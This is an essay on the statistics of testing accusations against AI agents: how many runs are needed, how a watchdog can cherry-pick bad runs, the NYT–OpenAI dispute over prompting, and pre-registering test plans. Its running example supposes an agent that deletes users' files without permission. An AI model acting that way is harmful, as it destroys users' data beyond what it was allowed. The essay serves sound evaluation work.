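| Alarming rate | Fresh runs | Uphold if at least | False-accusation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 2 misbehave | 1.4% |
| 10% | 52 | 3 misbehave | 1.5% |
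| 5% | 132 | 4 misbehave | 4.4% |
| 3% | 390 | 8 misbehave | 4.5% |
| 2% | about 1,235 | 19 misbehave | 4.6% |

An approximate formula explains the growth. If p₀ is the tolerated rate and p₁ the alarming rate,

n ≈ ( z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z_α is 1.645 for a 5% false-accusation risk, and z_β is 1.282 for 90% power. The two square roots measure how much a single run's result varies at each rate. The denominator is the square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap would quadruple the number of runs if nothing else changed. Lowering the alarming rate from 3% to 2% halves the gap but multiplies the number of runs by only about 3.2, because results vary a little less at the lower rate.

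The formula uses the same normal approximation as the Wald interval, and its answers are too low. For 1% against 10%, it gives 38 runs instead of 52. For 1% against 2%, it gives about 1,180, which is close to the exact answer. The formula is fine for a rough estimate, but the reviewer should use the binomial distribution to set the final number of runs and the threshold.

The number of runs needed depends on the rates themselves as well as the gap between them. Telling 0.1% from 1% takes 531 runs with a threshold of three. Both rates are a tenth of those in the 52-run design, so a reviewer needs about ten times as many runs to expect the same number of misbehaving ones.

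### Comparing two models

Comparing a new version of a model with its predecessor takes more runs, because both rates are unknown.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived a general formula for planning comparisons of language models. For one scenario with yes-or-no results it reduces to the standard formula for two proportions:

n per model = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (p_A − p_B)²

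The first z is 1.96 for a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, in either direction. With z_β at 1.282, the squared sum is about 10.5. If the watchdog alleges that the new version misbehaves in 10% of runs and the old one in 5%, the reviewer needs

10.5 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.05² ≈ 578

runs of each model, or 1,156 in total. By the approximate formula in the previous section, testing the new version against a fixed tolerated rate of 5% takes about 220. Part of the saving comes from looking for a difference in only one direction, but most of it comes from not having to measure the old version. So if the real complaint is that the new version deletes too many files, the reviewer should ask the watchdog to drop the comparison.

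When a comparison covers many scenarios, the reviewer must also decide how often to repeat each one. Miller separates variation in the models' average results across scenarios from variation between runs of the same scenario. Repetition reduces only the second kind.

One of Miller's examples compares two models on 198 questions with 80% power, where the models tend to do badly on the same questions. Because of an arithmetic slip, Miller gives the variance of the difference between the models' average scores on a question as 1/9 instead of 1/12. With the corrected value, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 12.9 percentage points when each model answers every question once. It falls to 6.8 points with ten answers per question, and even unlimited repetition would only lower it to 5.7. A reviewer who has already repeated each scenario several times therefore gains more from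 adding new scenarios than from further repetition, provided that the accusation covers the new scenarios.

Running both models on the same scenarios and comparing the results scenario by scenario also helps, because differences in difficulty then partly cancel out. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on the same questions. This method doesn't help when the accusation is about a single scenario.

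### Setting the two rates

Statistics can't supply the tolerated and alarming rates. They depend on how much harm one event does and how often people use the model.

Suppose an agent tidies a company's files 200 times a month, which saves $3,000 of work. Each wrongful deletion costs $500, because someone has to restore the file from a backup. At a misbehaviour rate of p, deletions cost an average of 200 × $500 × p a month, which is $1,000 at 1% and $10,000 at 10%. At 3%, deletions cost as much as the agent saves, so it stops being worth using. The tolerated rate should be below 3% and the alarming rate above it, so the 52-run design for 1% against 10% is reasonable. It would be too coarse if reviewers also had to catch a 4% rate reliably, at which deletions cost $1,000 a month more than the agent saves.

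Averages are less useful when a single event would be a disaster. The chance of at least one event in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the system deletes a file in 1% of uses, the company has an 87% chance of at least one deletion in 200 uses. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 18%. If the company has no backups and accepts at most a 5% chance of losing a file in a month of 200 uses, the rate must be no higher than about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

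To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the reviewer would need about 11,700 clean runs, or 58 for every planned use. This ratio is the same for any number of uses. Repeated runs can't provide such evidence for a model that people use a million times a day, so the reviewer needs other methods.

N also depends on whose risk the reviewer is judging. A customer who runs an agent 200 times a month may reasonably tolerate a 0.1% deletion rate. The agent's developer should not if its customers run the agent a million times a day in total, because that rate would cause about 1,000 deletions a day.

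Researchers at Princeton University, in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), point out that aircraft systems must meet a specific reliability target for each category of consequence before they enter service. They propose something similar for AI, where one agent's failure may be a badly formatted answer and another's a deleted production database. They also argue that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. A higher rate of the same misbehaviour could therefore be tolerable if someone checks each action before it takes effect.

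Sometimes the developer has already published a figure. If it has told customers that its agent deletes files in fewer than one run in 200, the reviewer can use 0.5% as the tolerated rate without having to argue for it. The reviewer should still fix both rates before seeing the results. Once the results are known, a watchdog has an incentive to argue for a tolerated rate just below the observed one, and the developer has an incentive to argue for one just above it.

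### Are long agent runs too expensive to repeat?

A common objection to requiring many runs is that an agent's run, unlike a short chatbot answer, can take hours and use expensive tools. Suppose each run costs $50 in computing and takes a person half an hour to label. The 52-run test then costs $2,600 and needs 26 hours of labelling, which is affordable when the verdict could take a commercial product off the market. The objection is much stronger for the 1,156-run comparison, which would cost $57,800 and need 578 hours of labelling.

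In EU law, how many runs to require is a question of proportionality. According to *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, published by the research organisation RAND, this principle requires the regulator to match its actions to their objectives, so that evaluations provide meaningful information about risk without overburdening developers. By that standard, a reviewer shouldn't demand hundreds of runs to settle a minor complaint.

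But the expense doesn't make a small sample any more informative. A reviewer who can afford only a few runs has to accept a weaker conclusion and state it openly. Each of the following designs has a tolerated rate of 1% and a false-accusation risk below 5%:

| Fresh runs | Uphold if at least | True rate at which power is 90% | 95% upper bound if all runs are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 misbehaves | 37% | 45% |
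| 10 | 2 misbehave | 34% | 26% |
| 20 | 2 misbehave | 18% | 14% |
| 52 | 3 misbehave | 10% | 5.6% |

Five runs distinguish reasonably well between misbehavior rates of 1% and 37%, but poorly between 1% and 10%, because a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of showing no misbehavior in five.

Small samples are much better at supporting an accusation than at refuting one. If two of five fresh runs misbehave, the reviewer can be confident that the rate is above 1%, since a model with that rate would misbehave at least twice in only about one in a thousand such tests. If all five runs are clean, the reviewer has not confirmed the accusation, but the developer shouldn't be able to claim that the test cleared the model.

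Five to ten repetitions are fairly typical in AI evaluation. The Princeton University researchers ran each task five times, which is useful for checking whether an agent behaves consistently but not for measuring a low misbehaviour rate. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that for many common metrics, even five to ten responses per test item are too few for reliable significance tests.

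The reviewer can also save time by doing the runs in parallel, so 52 two-hour runs needn't take much more than two hours. With a method designed for early stopping, the reviewer can stop once the evidence is clear. Stopping the 52-run test whenever the results look convincing would invalidate its error rates, but the reviewer can safely stop at the third misbehaving run because the remaining runs can't change the verdict.

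### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance increasingly recommends repeated runs and power calculations, but it rarely specifies how many runs to use. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for comment until the end of March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary.

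The Princeton University researchers objected that the draft treats the number of trials per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, when repeated runs should be a basic requirement. For accusations, they are right that runs should be repeated, but the requirement doesn't help much unless someone calculates how many runs are needed.

A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers how to analyze results. In its announcement, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST says that no single formula for quantifying AI performance suits every case. It asks evaluators to make clear whether a result applies only to the questions in the test or to the wider set of similar questions. More trials per question make both estimates more precise, but the estimate for the wider set remains more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that set.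 A reviewer has to make the same distinction when a watchdog tests ten scenarios and then accuses the model of misbehaving "in office work".

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to developers of the most advanced models who sign it. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories promise that their evaluations will have "internal validity", meaning results that are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. The code's examples of how to show this include using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance and power, and re-running evaluations several times under different conditions. These examples are not separate obligations, and the code doesn't define "large enough".

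The code is firmer about resources. Signatories must give evaluation teams enough time, and enough computing power for long runs, parallel execution and re-runs. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. A signatory can't easily argue that repetition is too expensive in principle, although it can still dispute how many runs are necessary.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the most recent guidance. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government bodies from nine countries and the EU. It advises evaluators to run multiple trials per item and record the number. It also recommends using power analysis "where possible" to determine the number of items, and balancing statistical power against the budget. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations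 count as good practice.

But the network's guidance is mostly about what models can do. It excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and leaves the special problems of testing agents to other documents. Most accusations of misbehaviour are about an agent's propensities, so the guidance applies to them only by analogy.

IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more effort on unusual cases when the risk is higher. It separately recommends repeating at least a representative part of the test to check whether the results are stable. If a reviewer draws the prompts at random from the topic and runs each one once, 30 prompts give just over a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with an average rate of 10%. If 200 prompts all give clean results, the 95% upper bound on that average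 is 1.5%. Both figures describe the average across prompts, and a single prompt could trigger the behaviour half the time and still give a clean result on its only run.

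## What can a biased watchdog gain by choosing which runs to show?

The intervals and run counts in the last two sections assume that the reviewer sees every run. A watchdog that profits from upheld accusations has a reason to show only the runs in which the model misbehaves. It can run the scenario many times, keep one genuine recording of the model deleting files, and throw away the rest. The recording will pass any authenticity check.

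### The arithmetic of hidden attempts

Suppose the watchdog makes N runs and shows the reviewer one misbehaving run if it has one. As with the chance of at least one deletion in N uses, the watchdog has something to show with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

The last column of the table compares a model that misbehaves in 20% of runs with one that misbehaves in 0.5%. It gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is the first model's chance of producing the evidence divided by the second's. Seeing the recording should multiply the reviewer's odds in favour of the 20% model by this ratio.

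| Runs made (N) | Chance of a bad run to show, at 20% | Chance of a bad run to show, at 0.5% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5% | 40 |
| 10 | 89% | 4.9% | 18 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 39% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99.3% | 1.01 |

A reviewer starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely, then sees a watchdog's recording of one bad run. If the watchdog made only that run, the reviewer should be 98% sure of the higher rate. If it made 100 runs, the same recording should leave the reviewer 72% sure, and if it made 1,000, barely above 50%.

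Usually the reviewer doesn't know N and has to average over the possibilities. If 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 runs seem equally likely, the watchdog would have a bad run to show 77% of the time for the 20% model and 36% of the time for the 0.5% model, a ratio of only 2.1. This is unfair to an honest watchdog that made one run and saw a deletion. Its evidence favors the 20% model by 40 to 1, but it has no way to show that it didn't make a thousand runs.

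The search is often cheap. Finding one bad run takes 1/p runs on average, which is 200 for the 0.5% model. Those 200 runs cost $10,000 at $50 each, the cost of the long agent runs in the previous section, or $2 for short chatbot answers at one cent each. If the reviewer upholds accusations based on one authentic recording, the search is profitable on average whenever the reward exceeds the cost of a run divided by p. Even after 500 clean runs, the next run still has a 0.5% chance of showing a deletion, so clean runs give a watchdog that knows the rate no financial reason to stop.

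### Choosing seeds, batches and scenarios

Replaying a run exactly doesn't show whether its seed was the only bad one in a thousand. Asking for more seeds doesn't solve this problem if the watchdog picks them. If a model makes a deletion in 0.5% of runs, the watchdog needs 10,400 runs on average to collect 52 seeds that all lead to one. A reviewer who replayed those seeds and treated them as a random sample would get a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 93% to 100% for the deletion rate.

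A subtler watchdog could leave each batch of runs intact and choose among batches. Under the 52-run test in the previous section, an accusation is upheld if the AI misbehaves in at least three runs, which happens about 1.5% of the time when the true rate of misbehavior is 1%. A watchdog that repeats the test 45 times, for a total of 2,340 runs, has an even chance of getting at least one batch that meets this threshold. It can then submit that batch complete with its clean runs, and if the seeds are numbered, say, 1,001 to 1,052, they won't look suspicious.

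The watchdog can also choose which scenarios to show. Suppose it tries 100 scenarios with 20 runs each, and the model misbehaves in 1% of runs in every scenario. There is an 82% chance that at least one scenario produces two or more bad runs, an apparent rate of 10% or higher. Anyone who ran that scenario again could detect the fluke, because the rate would usually fall back towards 1%.

However, a model can misbehave more often in some scenarios than in others. A watchdog that searches 1,000 scenarios and finds one where the model misbehaves half the time has made a real discovery, and fresh runs of that scenario will confirm it. But those runs won't support a claim about the model's behaviour in general, because the watchdog picked the scenario for its bad results.

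### What a sceptical reviewer can infer

Economists have long studied this kind of selection, often with a seller in the watchdog's place. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has N facts about a product and can withhold but not misstate them. If the buyer can detect any withholding, and communication costs nothing, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision. The buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, so a salesman whose hidden facts are better than the buyer assumes gains by revealing them.

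The same reasoning would restrain a watchdog if the reviewer could verify how many runs it made. If a watchdog made 100 runs, was free to show them all, and showed only one deletion, the reviewer should assume that the other 99 were clean. A watchdog with 20 deletions would therefore show all 20.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the N facts. This version has an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable facts and the buyer, expecting this, assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst reported one. In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. A reviewer who agrees to look at one recording is in much the same position as this buyer. Milgrom mentioned the harder case in which the buyer can't verify N, but did not analyse it.

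Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, asked how much choice to give a sender who can disclose only part of what they know. They found that rules limiting this choice can make disclosures more informative. In their model, the sender can show one of several yes-or-no signals, as a watchdog does when it submits a single run. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, point out that in this setting a larger N does not always make the evidence worse, although under some conditions the evidence eventually becomes worthless.

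For example, suppose half of all accused models are 20% models and half are 0.5% models, and the reviewer upholds an accusation whenever the watchdog produces a bad run. If the watchdog always makes exactly one run, the reviewer is wrong 40% of the time, mostly because the 20% model usually behaves well. With ten runs the error rate is 8%, and with 17 it reaches its minimum of about 5%. The error rate then rises to 20% at 100 runs and almost 50% at 1,000, which is about as bad as guessing. So a watchdog's search is useful if it is fairly short and the reviewer knows how long it was.

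### When selection helps the reviewer

With some kinds of data, a reviewer can benefit even when the watchdog picks from a very large number of runs. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared an evaluator who sees random observations with one who sees the highest of a larger number of draws and knows how many there were. Selection raises the observation on average, and the evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the expected increase. Selection also changes how much the observation varies, which determines whether the evaluator gains or loses.

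If the noise in each observation follows the normal curve, the evaluator gains from the selection. The highest of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations too high, but its standard deviation is 0.43 times that of a single draw. Correcting for the bias therefore gives the evaluator a much more precise estimate than one random draw would. With exponential noise, which produces extreme values more often, the evaluator loses, because the standard deviation of the highest of 100 draws is about 1.28 times that of a single draw. With a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve used to model extreme events, selection makes no difference.

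For one observation, the effect of selection depends on F(x), the probability that the noise is below x. More selection helps if log(−log F) is concave and harms if it is convex. Roughly, selection helps when extreme values are rarer than in the Gumbel distribution. With normal noise, the evaluator learns the truth almost exactly as the number of draws grows without limit.

Di Tillio and colleagues also considered a sender who secretly decides how many draws to make and pays for each. The evaluator can still work out how many draws a self-interested sender would make. If draws are cheap enough and the noise is normally distributed, the evaluator does better by accepting one observation selected by the sender than by paying to examine a random sample of any size.

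A yes-or-no label can't get any worse than "misbehaved", and both models can reach that label. Once N is large enough, even the 0.5% model will almost always produce at least one misbehaving run, so the shown run no longer helps readers tell the two apart. It could still help if each run gave a measurement, such as the amount of money lost, and worse models shifted the whole distribution upwards. The worst of 1,000 runs would then tend to be worse for the worse model.

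Farina and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If there are finitely many possible signals and each can occur whatever the truth is, the information the receiver gets from a fixed number of disclosed signals falls to zero as N grows. Scoring each run from one to ten instead of yes or no would only delay the problem, provided that even the better model occasionally scores a ten.

Selection can also do more harm to a reviewer with high standards. In *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled a researcher who runs an experiment in two places and reports only the better result. In their symmetric example, the best possible result appears in 44% of reports instead of 25%. An evaluator who expects this gives good results less weight, but still ends up worse off if wrongly accepting the claim would be very harmful. The same applies to a reviewer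 who considers false accusations much worse than missed ones.

Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in a paper also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*, found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment on selected samples. Evaluators who leaned against approval did worse when manipulation was possible, while those who were neutral or leaned towards approval did better. The researchers in the experiment always gained from being able to manipulate, although the theory predicted that they would sometimes lose.

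### Does the watchdog gain if the reviewer expects selection?

Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025), in *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, analysed a sender who pays for each draw, hides how many there were and shows only the highest. The sender wants to raise the receiver's belief as much as possible. If the receiver reasons perfectly, the sender gains nothing on average, because the receiver's beliefs must average out to the initial belief. The sender still has to sample, because the receiver would otherwise judge guilt from a mediocre result as if it were the highest of several draws. Even if each draw is very cheap, the total cost remains significant.

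In Lauermann and Wolinsky's model, a sender who knows that the truth is unfavourable may take more samples to imitate a favourable result. A watchdog needs about 445 runs of the 0.5% model to have the same 89% chance of finding a bad run as it would with ten runs of the 20% model. At $50 per run, the extra runs raise the cost from $500 to more than $22,000, which may be too much. At one cent per run, they raise it from ten cents to $4.45. A shown run is therefore better evidence when runs are expensive, if the reviewer has no other information about how many runs the watchdog made.

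The watchdog's advantage depends on the reviewer, and real reviewers fall somewhere between two extremes. If a reviewer takes recordings at face value, the watchdog can get almost any model condemned by searching for runs that look bad. It gains nothing on average against a perfectly rational reviewer in Lauermann and Wolinsky's model.

### How sceptical are people in practice?

Farina and colleagues measured this in an experiment with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. In each round, a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The urns contained balls with four letters:

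| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

One student, the sender, saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it at random. The sender could show another student, the receiver, at most K of these balls, but could not fake a ball. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when this estimate was higher, and receivers had a better chance of winning money when it was more accurate. Both knew N and K. The students played 30 rounds with changing partners and learned the truth after each round. Farina and colleagues analysed the last 15 rounds, after everyone had time to learn.

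The six treatments varied how many balls senders could show (one or three) and how many they had to choose from (exactly that many, 10 or 50). The middle columns in this table are correlations between the urn's true colour and an estimate of it, so 1 would mean that the receiver always knew the colour and 0 that the receiver learned nothing. "Available" is the correlation that a perfect reader of the senders' actual messages would have achieved. The last column shows how much receivers overestimated the probability of a red urn, on average, compared with that perfect reader.

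| Balls shown (K) | Balls drawn (N) | Predicted by theory | Available | Achieved by receivers | Overestimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 12.1 |

Senders with no extra balls to choose from often hid bad ones, and showed only about two-thirds of the number allowed. Those with 10 or 50 balls nearly always showed as many as they could, and mostly picked the best. Across all treatments, 56% of senders followed the most selective strategy in at least 80% of the rounds.

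However, when the urn was yellow, a minority of senders avoided showing balls that would suggest it was red, although this cost them money. Farina and colleagues call them "deception-averse". These senders made up 17% of senders in the treatment with three balls out of 50, and they largely explain why messages from senders with 50 balls were more informative than the theory predicted. An AI watchdog rewarded for upheld accusations may not show similar restraint, because the reward does nothing to encourage it.

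Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more choice. When they saw a single A, they put the probability of a red urn at 82% on average if the sender had drawn one ball, and at 64% if the sender had drawn 50. The first figure is correct for a random ball, since 45/(45 + 10) is 82%. But 50 draws from a yellow urn include at least one A 99.5% of the time, so if every sender had shown the best ball, the correct answer for 50 draws would have been about 50%.

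When senders had more balls to choose from, receivers lowered their estimates by 17 to 28 points for messages that looked equally good. Given how senders actually behaved, receivers should have lowered them by 26 to 43 points. They made about two-thirds of this correction in three of the four comparisons and 80% in the other. Their mistakes were much smaller when senders showed every ball they had. Farina and colleagues can reproduce the overall pattern by assuming that some receivers understand selection and others take the evidence at face value.

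A reviewer of AI accusations would probably do worse than these students, who knew N and learned the truth after every round. A reviewer often doesn't know N or find out the truth, and so can't learn from past mistakes in the same way.

Requiring the watchdog to show more bad runs helps much less when it has many runs to choose from. In the experiment, raising the number of balls shown from one to three increased the receivers' correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 when senders had ten balls, but made no significant difference when they had 50. In the AI example, requiring three bad runs instead of one raises the likelihood ratio from 2.5 to about 70 if the watchdog has made 100 runs. If it has made 1,000, the ratio is only 1.1, because even the 0.5% model produces at least three bad runs 88% of the time.

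### "Tens of thousands of attempts"

The number of attempts became a public issue after The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained AI systems on its articles without permission. An exhibit to the complaint contained 100 examples in which, according to the newspaper, a version of GPT-4 reproduced several paragraphs of its articles.

On 26 February 2024, OpenAI (2024) asked the court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's lawsuit. It alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products and had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get these "highly anomalous results" (quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World in *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, 2024). It also accused the newspaper of exploiting a bug and using deceptive prompts.

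Ian Crosby, the Times's lead counsel, told Axios that what OpenAI called hacking was "simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence" of copying (*OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results*). The law firm McDonnell Boehnen Hulbert & Berghoff criticised OpenAI's motion to dismiss for presenting facts far beyond the complaint, and thought it looked more like an attempt to influence public opinion than to narrow the dispute (*OpenAI's Motion to Dismiss NY Times Lawsuit over ChatGPT*).

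Crosby's reply is good if the accusation is that the model can reproduce Times articles. Suppose a model had never encountered a certain 100-word passage but could guess each next word correctly half the time. Its chance of producing the whole passage would be 0.5^100 in one attempt, and still only about one in 10^25 in 50,000 attempts. A long verbatim copy is therefore strong evidence that the model had access to the text, even if it took many attempts.

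According to Axios, OpenAI also said that the Times had to upload specific articles to get the passages back. This claim is more relevant to that accusation, because if a prompt already contained the passage the model produced, the output would be no evidence of what the model had learned in training, even if it came on the first attempt.

The number of attempts matters much more if the accusation is that ChatGPT often gives its users Times articles. If OpenAI's phrase meant 50,000 attempts, 100 successes would be a rate of 0.2%. But the Times may have left other successes out of the exhibit, and if the testers varied their prompts as they went along, 0.2% would not be the misbehaviour rate for any one scenario. The rate could be much higher for the most effective prompts and much lower for ordinary users, who, as OpenAI pointed out, do not use its products in this way.

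Records of ordinary use would be better evidence of how often users receive copied text, because the users wrote the prompts themselves. In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) was contesting an order to hand over ChatGPT conversation logs in the combined copyright litigation that includes the Times's case. The logs would be open to the same objection as the exhibit if either side could choose which conversations to submit.

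### One run, a count or the full results

A watchdog that has made 100 runs could report them to the reviewer in several ways. The table shows how well each report distinguishes the 20% model from the 0.5% model, and gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the misbehaviour rate where possible.

| What the reviewer receives | Evidence on the two rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One bad run, with N hidden | Between 40 to 1 and 1 to 1 for 20% | None |
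| One bad run, with N = 100 disclosed | 2.5 to 1 for 20% | 0.025% to 100% |
| All 100 results, one bad | 60 million to 1 for 0.5% | 0.025% to 5.4% |
| All 100 results, 20 bad | More than 10^24 to 1 for 20% | 13% to 29% |

If the watchdog doesn't disclose N, a reviewer might assume it made only one run and wrongly conclude that the deletion rate was at least 2.5%. Disclosing N prevents this mistake, but the reviewer still knows only that somewhere from one to all 100 of the runs included a deletion.

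Seeing the full results can reverse the reviewer's conclusion. Each bad run multiplies the odds in favour of the 20% model by 40, and each clean run multiplies them by 0.8/0.995, or about 0.80. With 100 runs, five or fewer bad ones favour the 0.5% model, and six or more favour the 20% model. A single bad run looked like weak evidence of guilt when the watchdog disclosed only N, but if the reviewer learns that the other 99 runs were clean, the results together are overwhelming evidence for the lower rate.

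Sometimes the reviewer needs only N, the number of runs. If the watchdog stopped at its first bad run and reports that it was the hundredth, the reviewer can infer that the previous 99 were clean, and the odds are the same 60 million to 1. So a reviewer who asks how many runs the watchdog made should also ask why it stopped.

All of this information comes from the watchdog, which could make 1,000 runs and report only 100. The reviewer can avoid relying on the watchdog's honesty by making new runs under a protocol that fixes their number in advance.

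## What should a pre-registered sampling protocol fix in advance?

Even when the reviewer carries out the new runs, the two sides can argue afterwards about what counts as a deletion, whether to repeat a crashed run, or whether they had agreed on 52 runs. *Pre-registration* settles these questions before anyone knows which side the answers will favour. Liu and Tan (2026), in *TypedCSIP*, describe it as committing the protocol and analysis plan to a third party's time-stamped record before collecting the data.

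### Showing that the plan did not change

A *cryptographic hash* is a number that a public formula computes from a file. Election-audit rules published by the Washington State Legislature require a formula that makes any other file extremely unlikely to give the same number. The usual choice is SHA-256, whose output takes 64 characters to write down. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash.

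The watchdog writes the plan, computes its hash and gives the hash to the reviewer. When the watchdog later reveals the plan, anyone can recompute the hash. If the two hashes match, the plan is unchanged, because nobody knows a practical way to write a different plan with the same hash.

A hash can confirm what the plan contained but not when the watchdog wrote it. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, wrote each plan's hash into the file's header and marked the version in git, a program that records changes to files. An automatic check then rejects any silent edit. This works well to keep standards from drifting, but the owner of a git repository can usually rewrite its history, so a suspicious reviewer needs a copy of the hash outside the watchdog's control. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the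 program an LLM*, obtained a signed time stamp and three more from public services.

The hash also lets the watchdog keep the plan secret until the test, so the developer can't fix that one scenario first. If the plan is short and predictable, the developer could guess it and check the guess against the hash. The watchdog can prevent this by adding secret random text to the plan before hashing it. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, add 32 random bytes per file.

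### A plan for the file-deletion charge

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Accusation | The agent deletes users' files without permission in at least 10% of runs; 1% is tolerable |
| Accused model | Exact dated version, instructions, tools and temperature |
| Scenario | The prompt and a disk image, restored before every run |
| Judge and rubric | A program compares the disk before and after; losing any file that existed at the start counts, unless the user asked for it |
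| Runs and decision rule | 52 fresh runs; uphold if at least three misbehave |
| Crashed runs | Count any deletion before the crash; otherwise use the next seed on the list |
| Who makes the runs | The reviewer, from an ordinary customer account |
| Seeds | Computed from a public random number that appears after the reviewer receives the hash |
| Publication | Every run, including clean and crashed ones |

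The protocol should specify the model's version as well as its name, because a developer can change the system behind the name. Zhang's software checked the version identifier returned with every answer against the one in the plan and stopped if they differed. OpenAI has also offered a "fingerprint" with each answer, a code that changes when the company reconfigures its servers. Recording it would reveal a change during the test.

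The rubric matters because one borderline run can decide the verdict. If two runs clearly show deletions and in a third the agent emptied the recycle bin, the accusation depends on how the rubric defines "delete". A program can settle most such cases, but some charges, such as deception, need a judge that can interpret text. Zhang used AI models from two companies as judges. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the outputs, a person decided all the disputed cases. The plan has to specify that percentage too, or the losing side will be able to ask for human review after seeing the results.

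Liu and Tan fixed the number of training runs at 18 per system and ruled out adding more. A reviewer who wants to stop early needs a rule designed for that, also in the plan. Liu and Tan's paper shows why reviewers should also ask about earlier plans. Their first registered test, with nine runs, narrowly failed. They then registered a new one with 18 runs and a modified method, which passed, and they reported both. If a watchdog registers a second 52-run test after failing the first, its total chance of winning a baseless case rises from 1.5% to 3%, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the first test will still think it is 1.5%.

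The protocol should fix in advance how to handle crashed runs, because they give both sides room to cheat. Someone who can see that a run is going badly may find a reason to call it a technical failure. Liu and Tan therefore hid the results from the person supervising the runs. Their software repeated a run after a hardware failure, at most twice, and replaced a failed training run with the next one on a reserve list. In accusation cases, the misbehaviour may also cause the crash, for example if the agent deletes a file that its own software needs. Dropping such runs would hide the misbehaviour. Even if the crashes are unrelated to the misbehaviour, losing five of the 52 runs lowers the power from 90% to 86%.

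A developer that hosts the accused model could also cut off runs that are going wrong. If crashes are common, the reviewer should work out the verdict twice, first counting every unexplained crash as clean and then counting every one as misbehaviour. If the two verdicts differ, the test is inconclusive.

Publishing every run lets others recount the results. Liu and Tan released all 72 of their registered result files. Without the clean runs, readers would see only a few bad ones and have to guess the total number of runs.

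### The accused model already exists

In most sciences, pre-registration works because the data do not exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that studies of released language models lack this protection, because researchers can run the models at any time and as often as they like.

If a plan lists its own 52 seeds, a watchdog can privately pick 52 that produce deletions, then hash and time-stamp the plan. The hash is genuine and the plan never changes, but if the system allows exact replay, every run will show a deletion even if the true deletion rate is 0.5%.

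The protocol should require the seeds to be drawn after the watchdog has committed to the plan. The reviewer can draw them, or anyone can compute them from a public source of randomness. If the true rate is 1%, the 52-run test then has a 1.5% chance of upholding the charge, however many private runs the watchdog made beforehand, because those runs can't influence seeds drawn later.

The reviewer does not need to forbid private exploration or ask about it. Exploration is useful because the watchdog can learn from a few hundred more runs that an apparent weakness was a fluke, which saves the reviewer from testing it.

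### Dice rolled in public

Election officials have solved a similar problem with the *risk-limiting audit*, in which they check a random sample of paper ballots by hand to confirm that the machine count gave the right winner. The ballots, like the accused model, exist before the audit, so someone who knew which ones the auditors would check could make sure those matched the machine count, even if others didn't.

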